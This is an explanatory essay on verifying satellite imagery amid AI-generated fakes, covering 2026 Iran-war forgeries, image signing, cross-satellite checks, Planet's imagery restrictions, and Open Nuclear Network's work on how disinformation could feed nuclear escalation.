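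Satellogic signs its images later than that, when it generates the package for delivery, so the signature protects an image in transit and on the customer's computer but not during the company's own processing. Capella Space, which sells radar images, supplies hashes with each order. Despite the title of its *Digital signature digest file*, Capella's instructions mention no private key, which a digital signature requires. The customer's check would not detect a forgery if the forger could replace both the image and the file of hashes.

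Public programmes have taken similar steps. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth-observation programme, gives away images from its Sentinel satellites. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2023) described a service that signs a record of each event in an image's history, so that users can detect later alterations. The European Space Agency (ESA) has backed a project to authenticate data at every step from its origin to the final product. This project is closer to the 2016 proposal.

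It is unclear whether Planet, Airbus and Vantor (formerly Maxar) sign their images. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established operators deliver detailed records of the sensor, time, location and chain of custody. Stephen Wood of Vantor said that with an intact chain "nobody outside the organization could have touched an image". His assurance does not cover tampering by people inside the company, or pressure on them from a government.

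Digital signatures are little help in checking a satellite image on social media. A screenshot carries no signature, and most genuine satellite images shared online have none either, so a missing signature doesn't show that an image is fake.

### Generating and detecting a false landscape

In 2021 Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues showed how to generate a false satellite image of a real place. They took a map of one neighbourhood and produced two simulated satellite images of it, one using data from Seattle and the other using data from Beijing.

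datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, names CycleGAN as one of the algorithms they used. CycleGAN trains one neural network to turn maps into satellite images and another to turn satellite images back into maps. Further networks score how realistic the results are. The training also penalises any round trip, from map to image and back, that fails to return the original map. This keeps the streets roughly where they were while the buildings and vegetation take on the look of another city.

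The researchers looked for signs of fakery in the images' colours, spatial features and frequencies. Frequency analysis can reveal faint repeating patterns, which some generators leave when they enlarge a coarse internal picture to full size. Geoawesome, a website about mapping technology, warns that detectors often fail on images from a new generator, and that cropping, recompression and screenshots remove the traces detectors depend on. Most images on social media have been through at least one of these processes. Zhao told SpaceNews in 2026 that detection based on visual flaws or statistics would probably become less reliable as fakes grew more realistic.

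Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues (2024) reported in *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had acknowledged malicious AI alteration of satellite images but did not consider it widespread. They expected that to change.

### The fakes of the 2026 Iran war

That changed after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew more than 950,000 views.

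DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the "before" image to a Google Earth picture, dated 10 February 2025, of an American naval base in Bahrain, not Qatar. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape and the debris formed repeating patterns. The Taipei Times reported a simpler clue, a row of cars parked in exactly the same positions as in the Google Earth picture from the year before. Like the North Korean film editors, the forger had started from existing material, and investigators exposed the fake by finding the original.

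The fake could also mislead people who knew it was fake. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine images from Planet and Airbus showed damage there. Someone who learned only that the Tehran Times picture was false might have concluded that the base was untouched.

Other forgeries were cruder. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had the mark of Gemini, Google's AI model, visible in the corner. A detection program gave only 73% confidence that AI had made it, which suggests that such scores should be treated with caution. In another picture, the smoke plumes at a Qatari refinery were all at nearly the same stage because the forger had copied them. That picture came from an X account impersonating MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images.

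SpaceNews reported that MizarVision had posted on X a colour image of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base, and that Vantor recognised it as its own photograph. The satellite that took it produces only black-and-white pictures, so somebody had added the colour with AI. But MizarVision says it has no account on X, according to DW, so an impostor may have been responsible.

On 30 July 2026 Google made this sort of forgery even easier by adding an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. A researcher at the Federation of American Scientists used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the open-source researcher Henk van Ess said the tool had not refused any of his requests, including one for a nuclear plant in Iran. Google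 withdrew the tool after a day.

Google said in its defence that other Google Earth users could not see the generated images and that each one carried a watermark, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). The watermark, SynthID, is an invisible pattern that Google's software can detect. The news agency AFP found SynthID in a wartime picture that purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft. But a forger can use a generator that adds no watermark, so a picture without one could still be fake.

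### Checking against another satellite

Satellite companies argue that fakes are now easier to refute because so many satellites photograph the same places. In January 2026, a picture circulated online that supposedly showed the airport in Niamey, Niger, on fire after a militant attack. The satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport on the same day. Its analysts compared ground features in the two images and found that the circulated picture showed a different airport and that its smoke and flames were artificial.

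Hanham wrote in 2020 that having many sensors under the control of several states raised confidence in what they recorded. Ownership matters as much as the number of sensors because a government may be able to pressure companies in its own territory, but would have much more trouble getting a foreign competitor to alter its images in the same way. Two websites showing the same scene may both have bought the image from one company, however, so they are not always independent sources.

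The Iran war tested this argument because American companies restricted access to their images of the region. The Washington Post used Iranian satellite images to study damage to American bases and checked them against images from a European science satellite, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This is a good example of checking images against a source with different political ties. The European images were less sharp, so they would have been better at confirming large areas of damage than fine detail.

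Buildings and bomb craters are easy cases because they stay put. A mobile missile launcher may be in the open for only a couple of hours. As an illustration, suppose that a fake shows a launcher on a road during a particular two-hour period, and that each of several companies photographs the road once a day at a random time. The chance that at least one of n companies has an image from that period is

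1 − (1 − 2/24)ⁿ

This is about 8% for one company and about 35% for five, before allowing for cloud cover. An image of an empty road the following morning would not settle whether the launcher was real, because a real one could have driven away.

If a forger names the satellite and time, an analyst can use public orbital data to check whether the satellite was in the right position, without needing another photograph. The satellite's owner can also search its archive for the image. A careful forger would look up the orbit first, but could not put a matching image in the archive without breaking into the owner's systems.

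### Fooling the public and fooling inspectors

The Tehran Times picture only had to convince people long enough for them to share it. A treaty inspectorate is harder to fool because it can order its own images from a supplier it trusts, and order more if something looks odd. To deceive it, a state would have to tamper with the data on its way to the inspectors, get the supplier to do so, or build a decoy.

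The Federation of American Scientists made a similar distinction. It warned that a government might ask a mapping company to edit out a new missile silo, which would not fool another country's military intelligence but could seriously harm open-source analysts who rely on public platforms. In the Princeton University talk *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, Glaser (2023) likewise treated the subject as a problem for "citizen monitoring".

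Hanham's former colleagues at CNS fall between these two positions. They buy images directly from companies, but they also use Google Earth, which supplied part of the construction history of the suspected enrichment plant at Kangson. If someone had altered those older images, the team might have got the plant's age wrong.

Inspectors depend on outsiders to some extent. Patton and colleagues noted in 2016 that the IAEA could not buy images to search wide areas, so it benefits when others find suspicious sites. A fake image of a secret plant might therefore waste some of the agency's time. It probably wouldn't do much more harm, since the agency could order a new image and see whether the building existed.

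Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told NPR that governments would now be more likely to dismiss real satellite images as fake. This could harm verification more than a successful forgery, because inspectors might be certain that a state was cheating and still fail to convince the other governments that have to decide how to respond.

Signatures would help because any government could check one with the public key instead of trusting the inspectors. An accused state could still claim that the satellite company had altered the picture before signing it. That claim would be much harder to defend if the satellite itself had signed the raw data, and the dispute would then be about what the building in the picture was for.

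## Can openly shared analysis make a nuclear crisis less dangerous?

At Open Nuclear Network (ONN), Hanham worked on how public evidence might help prevent a leader in a crisis from using a nuclear weapon because of a false belief about the other side. Leaders may have only hours to decide, whereas governments can argue for months about whether a state has broken a treaty.

### How ONN planned to reduce the risk

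The One Earth Future Foundation launched Open Nuclear Network (ONN) to reduce the risk that a state would use nuclear weapons in response to human or technical error, uncertainty or misdirection. For example, a faulty sensor might show an incoming missile, a commander might be unable to tell whether a rocket carries a satellite or a warhead, or someone might release a forged picture of a bombed airfield to provoke a military response. Better information might change what a leader does in each of these cases, but ONN had much less to offer against a leader who understood the situation and still chose to attack.

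ONN's analysts, who came from several countries, would establish the facts from open sources. Its "Engagement Network" of accomplished, well-connected people would help start dialogue between leaders. An analyst who posts a finding online may reach thousands of readers but miss the few officials who urgently need it. Vienna suited the plan because the IAEA and many disarmament diplomats are based there. Outsiders can hardly judge how well the network has done, since a leader who backs down after a private conversation has little reason to say so.

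Open Nuclear Network's (ONN's) *Melissa Hanham Interviewed by Arms Control Wonk* presented Datayo, the software platform Hanham directed, as a tool for "regular folks", a wider audience than Geo4Nonpro's invited experts. It is unclear what happened to Datayo. ONN now belongs to the organisation PAX sapiens and has moved further into AI. In May 2025, its staff led about 50 people through a forecasting exercise on AI and nuclear risk, according to ONN's *ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague*. ONN also employs a researcher who works on countering nuclear disinformation, according to ONN's *Daihan Cheng*.

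### A train with unknown cargo

In March 2019, days after a summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un ended without a deal, satellite images showed activity at two North Korean rocket sites. A launch would have damaged what remained of the talks. Reporters asked Hanham what the images of the second site meant.

"I can definitely say the train has left the station," Hanham said in Open Nuclear Network's *Activity At 2nd North Korean Missile Site Indicates Possible Launch Preparations*. She could not tell from the pictures what the train was carrying. It might have been a civilian rocket for launching satellites or an intercontinental missile.

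A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far such a train should move an analyst. Suppose that before seeing the image she puts the chance of launch preparations at 10%. Suppose also that a train leaves in 90% of the weeks when North Korea is preparing a launch, and in 30% of ordinary weeks. After she sees that the train has gone, the chance of preparations is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%

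The departure makes a launch two and a half times as likely as before, but the odds are still three to one against. A headline announcing an imminent launch would leave out those odds. North Korea launched neither a satellite nor an intercontinental missile in 2019, and Hanham had made no claim she needed to retract. The lack of a launch doesn't prove there were no preparations, because the government could have called them off.

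Analysts sometimes also estimate what a vehicle is carrying. In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published an Airbus satellite image of a truck with 18 containers outside a tunnel at Isfahan in Iran, and judged that it was "likely" moving highly enriched uranium. Up to 540 kilograms, possibly Iran's whole stock, could have gone into the tunnels. The image was taken on 9 June 2025, more than nine months before publication, but during a crisis an analyst might have only an afternoon to make such a judgment.

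### The case for wide access

Hanham argued for sharing satellite data in a 2020 essay she wrote for Borrett and colleagues. During the Cold War, only a few powerful states could watch the Earth from space. By 2020, companies and many more governments were doing it, so a state could no longer rely on its own laws to keep images of a place from the public. Her example was a US rule that barred American companies from distributing images of Israeli-controlled territory with pixels smaller than two metres. The United States relaxed the rule in July 2020 because foreign companies were already sharing images with 0.4-metre pixels, which have 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

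She also valued commercial images because they can be shared. A government that shows a spy-satellite photograph reveals something about the satellite, so it often asks other countries to take its word instead. Anyone can examine a commercial image, so countries without military intelligence agencies can take part in arms control. In a crisis, a small state told by an ally that its neighbour is fuelling missiles could have its own experts examine the same commercial image before mobilising.

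Hanham conceded that states may fear open satellite data will help an adversary aim nuclear weapons at them, and that advanced countries had gained most from the technology. The subsidies and training she proposed address only the inequality. They would probably make the targeting problem slightly worse, because people who learn to find missile launchers for a treaty body could use the same skills to help an air force.

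### Planet's restrictions in 2026

The Iran war tested both her argument and her concessions. Soon after it began, Planet lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said at the time that they were not acting on government orders.

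On 4 April Planet went further, telling customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region taken since 9 March, at the US government's request. It would make exceptions for urgent needs or in the public interest. Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the sky go dark* quoted the email, in which Planet said Washington had asked all providers to withhold images "voluntarily". But Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

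Officials worried that Iran could use commercial images to attack American troops, which is close to the first drawback Hanham had conceded. A two-week delay makes an image nearly useless for hitting a moving ship or aircraft. It does little to protect a hangar, whose position Iran already knows, although it could keep Iran from using fresh pictures of damage to decide whether to strike again. The case for withholding images for months is weaker. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought the policy would limit what Americans knew about the war more than it would change the fighting. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), she said that no earlier restriction seemed to have covered such a large region.

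In July, almost four months after the blackout's starting date, Planet restored access to images of nearly 800 places in Iran, allowing outside analysts to study the damage. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026), relaying a BBC investigation, reported the military analysis company Janes had identified ammunition depots, missile infrastructure and nuclear facilities among the targets.

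Restrictions on satellite imagery continued into the autumn, and in November the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times that they had extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon. Ballinger and Toombs thought the restrictions would harm work such as monitoring Iran's nuclear programme, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). The European Union confirmed that it restricted its own images too, and an investigation found that its images of Gaza and the West Bank arrived 24 hours late, according to Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026).

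Hanham was right that no state has a monopoly on satellite imagery. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. But as Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) explained, an adversary could still obtain images while journalists and aid organisations lost them.

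Her essay also considered control through national legislation, but Washington, the satellite companies' largest customer, only had to make a request. The House intelligence committee has since asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could increase Washington's influence over them. An organisation like ONN therefore needs contracts with suppliers in several countries before a crisis starts, and enough money to pay for them.

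### Deciding what not to publish

An analyst who has access to images must still decide what to make public. Hanham faced this decision when North Korea showed off a round object that it presented as a nuclear warhead small and light enough for a missile. She estimated the object's size from pictures of the building taken from several angles. She also examined every wire, hexagon and pentagon on its surface and compared it with images of other warheads. She then grew worried about how much she had learned and did not publish the measurements or the comparison.

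In *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (2020), Hanham and ONN analyst Jaewoo Shin described a dilemma they had not resolved. The public needs to know roughly what North Korea can do, but details of a warhead might help somebody design one. Publishing only the conclusion protects the details but requires readers to trust the analyst, which is what Hanham disliked about secret intelligence. One person's silence also has limited effect, because others may publish the details. A newspaper, for example, described the method a student at CNS had used to measure a North Korean warhead.

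ONN and the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, held a workshop on such questions for analysts, journalists and satellite companies. Few participants came from Asia, Africa or South America, an imbalance Hanham also saw in the technology. Participants said they felt pressure to be accurate, fast and newsworthy at once. They had almost no guidance, and most of what existed was for journalists, scientists or human rights activists.

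Hanham and Shin wanted ONN's staff to adopt a code of ethics by consensus. It would commit them to accuracy, independence and openness about their work, and require them to separate facts from commentary. They did not want a checklist, because an analyst could tick every box and still do harm. ONN also planned internal peer review and red-teaming, in which colleagues and trusted outsiders try to disprove a finding before publication. For the train, a red team might have asked how often trains left that station in weeks without a launch, because that figure, the 30% in the calculation above, is needed to judge how strongly the departure suggests a launch.

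Hanham and Shin were also preparing a way to handle disagreements within the team. They said they wanted to work faster without giving up this checking, and that donors should pay for ethical training as well as technical skills. But review always takes time, so a rival who skips it will publish first.

### How disinformation could lead to escalation

Hanham has said very little in public about AI-generated disinformation, and she seems not to have said whether it could start a nuclear war. ONN's reference to "misdirection" is the closest her work comes to the subject. Others have developed the argument, most fully in the March 2026 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

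In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University wrote that large language models produce huge volumes of text, and increasingly images and video, and demand far less expertise than older methods. More people can therefore flood a crisis with falsehoods. In a passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), Lin argued that the analysts who advise leaders have to treat plausible false leads as potentially meaningful. As the analysts fall behind, leaders have less time to decide, and people under that pressure rely more on their biases. A fake report of something very unlikely could then prompt a decision with enormous consequences.

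Fakes can overload analysts even if nobody believes them. For example, if a team can check 20 leads a day and receives 20, five of them genuine, it can check them all. If a forger adds 180 fakes a day that look just as plausible until they are checked, the team can check only one lead in ten. It will then reach an average of one genuine lead every two days, even if it easily recognizes every fake it examines.

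Lin set out three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that leads to a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In *Introduction*, Drollette (2026) explained that AI could shape perceptions in such crises, contaminate intelligence and disrupt nuclear signalling, the steps by which nuclear states show their intentions, such as moving bombers or announcing an exercise. If a forged order made an exercise look like preparation for an attack, the other side might respond to a threat that nobody had made. The scenarios show how the steps could connect, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real crisis would go through all of them.

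Real cases are more ambiguous. In the same issue, Polina Sinovets examined Russia's claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. According to Drollette's summary, Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to prepare a justification for using a tactical nuclear weapon. In this account, he aimed to frighten Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro river. Satellite images could not have shown whether Russia's claim was true, because a dirty bomb is small enough to fit in a shed. Ukraine invited IAEA inspectors, who reported on 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at the sites.

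The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* describes a more recent case. After India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The two countries still agreed to a ceasefire that day, and it is unknown how far the fakes influenced either government. The Center argues that such material "does not need to be believed" if it creates enough uncertainty to make caution look weak.

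### When would publishing help?

Openly shared analysis is too slow to help in some nuclear crises. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and no outside analyst could buy an image, interpret it and reach a president in that time. ONN could not have helped Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false because he knew the system could fail. In a Foreign Affairs article summarised in Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, Erin Dumbacher warns that automated warning systems and convincing fakes could together produce fatal mistakes. Public analysis offers little protection against such mistakes once a warning has been issued.

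Openly shared analysis could do more in the days before. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 lasted four days, long enough for a satellite to photograph an airfield and show that its runway was intact. With a delay like the one Planet imposed in March 2026, the images would have arrived well after the ceasefire. The fake recording would have been harder to rebut. Analysts could have looked for launchers leaving their bases, but finding none would not have ruled out an alert.

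Publication would also help a leader who already knows that a report is false. India, for instance, has its own satellites, but a prime minister under pressure to retaliate might still want evidence from outside the government, because voters and foreign governments could check it themselves.

A hasty finding could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose an analyst mistakenly reports that one state is preparing missiles, and its neighbour puts its forces on alert. The first state sees this and responds. By the time the analyst withdraws the claim, both sides have real military movements to worry about. Publishing software detections unchecked increases this danger, since most detections of something as rare as a missile launcher may be false. Hanham's handling of the train is a good model. She reported the movement she could see and named two possible cargoes without choosing between them.

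Accurate findings can be dangerous. A state hides its mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. If an analyst published their positions during a crisis, the state might fear losing them and be tempted to fire first. ONN's contacts could instead pass a warning to officials without putting coordinates online. They would have to choose those officials carefully, because privately telling one government where another keeps its launchers would be hard to distinguish from spying.
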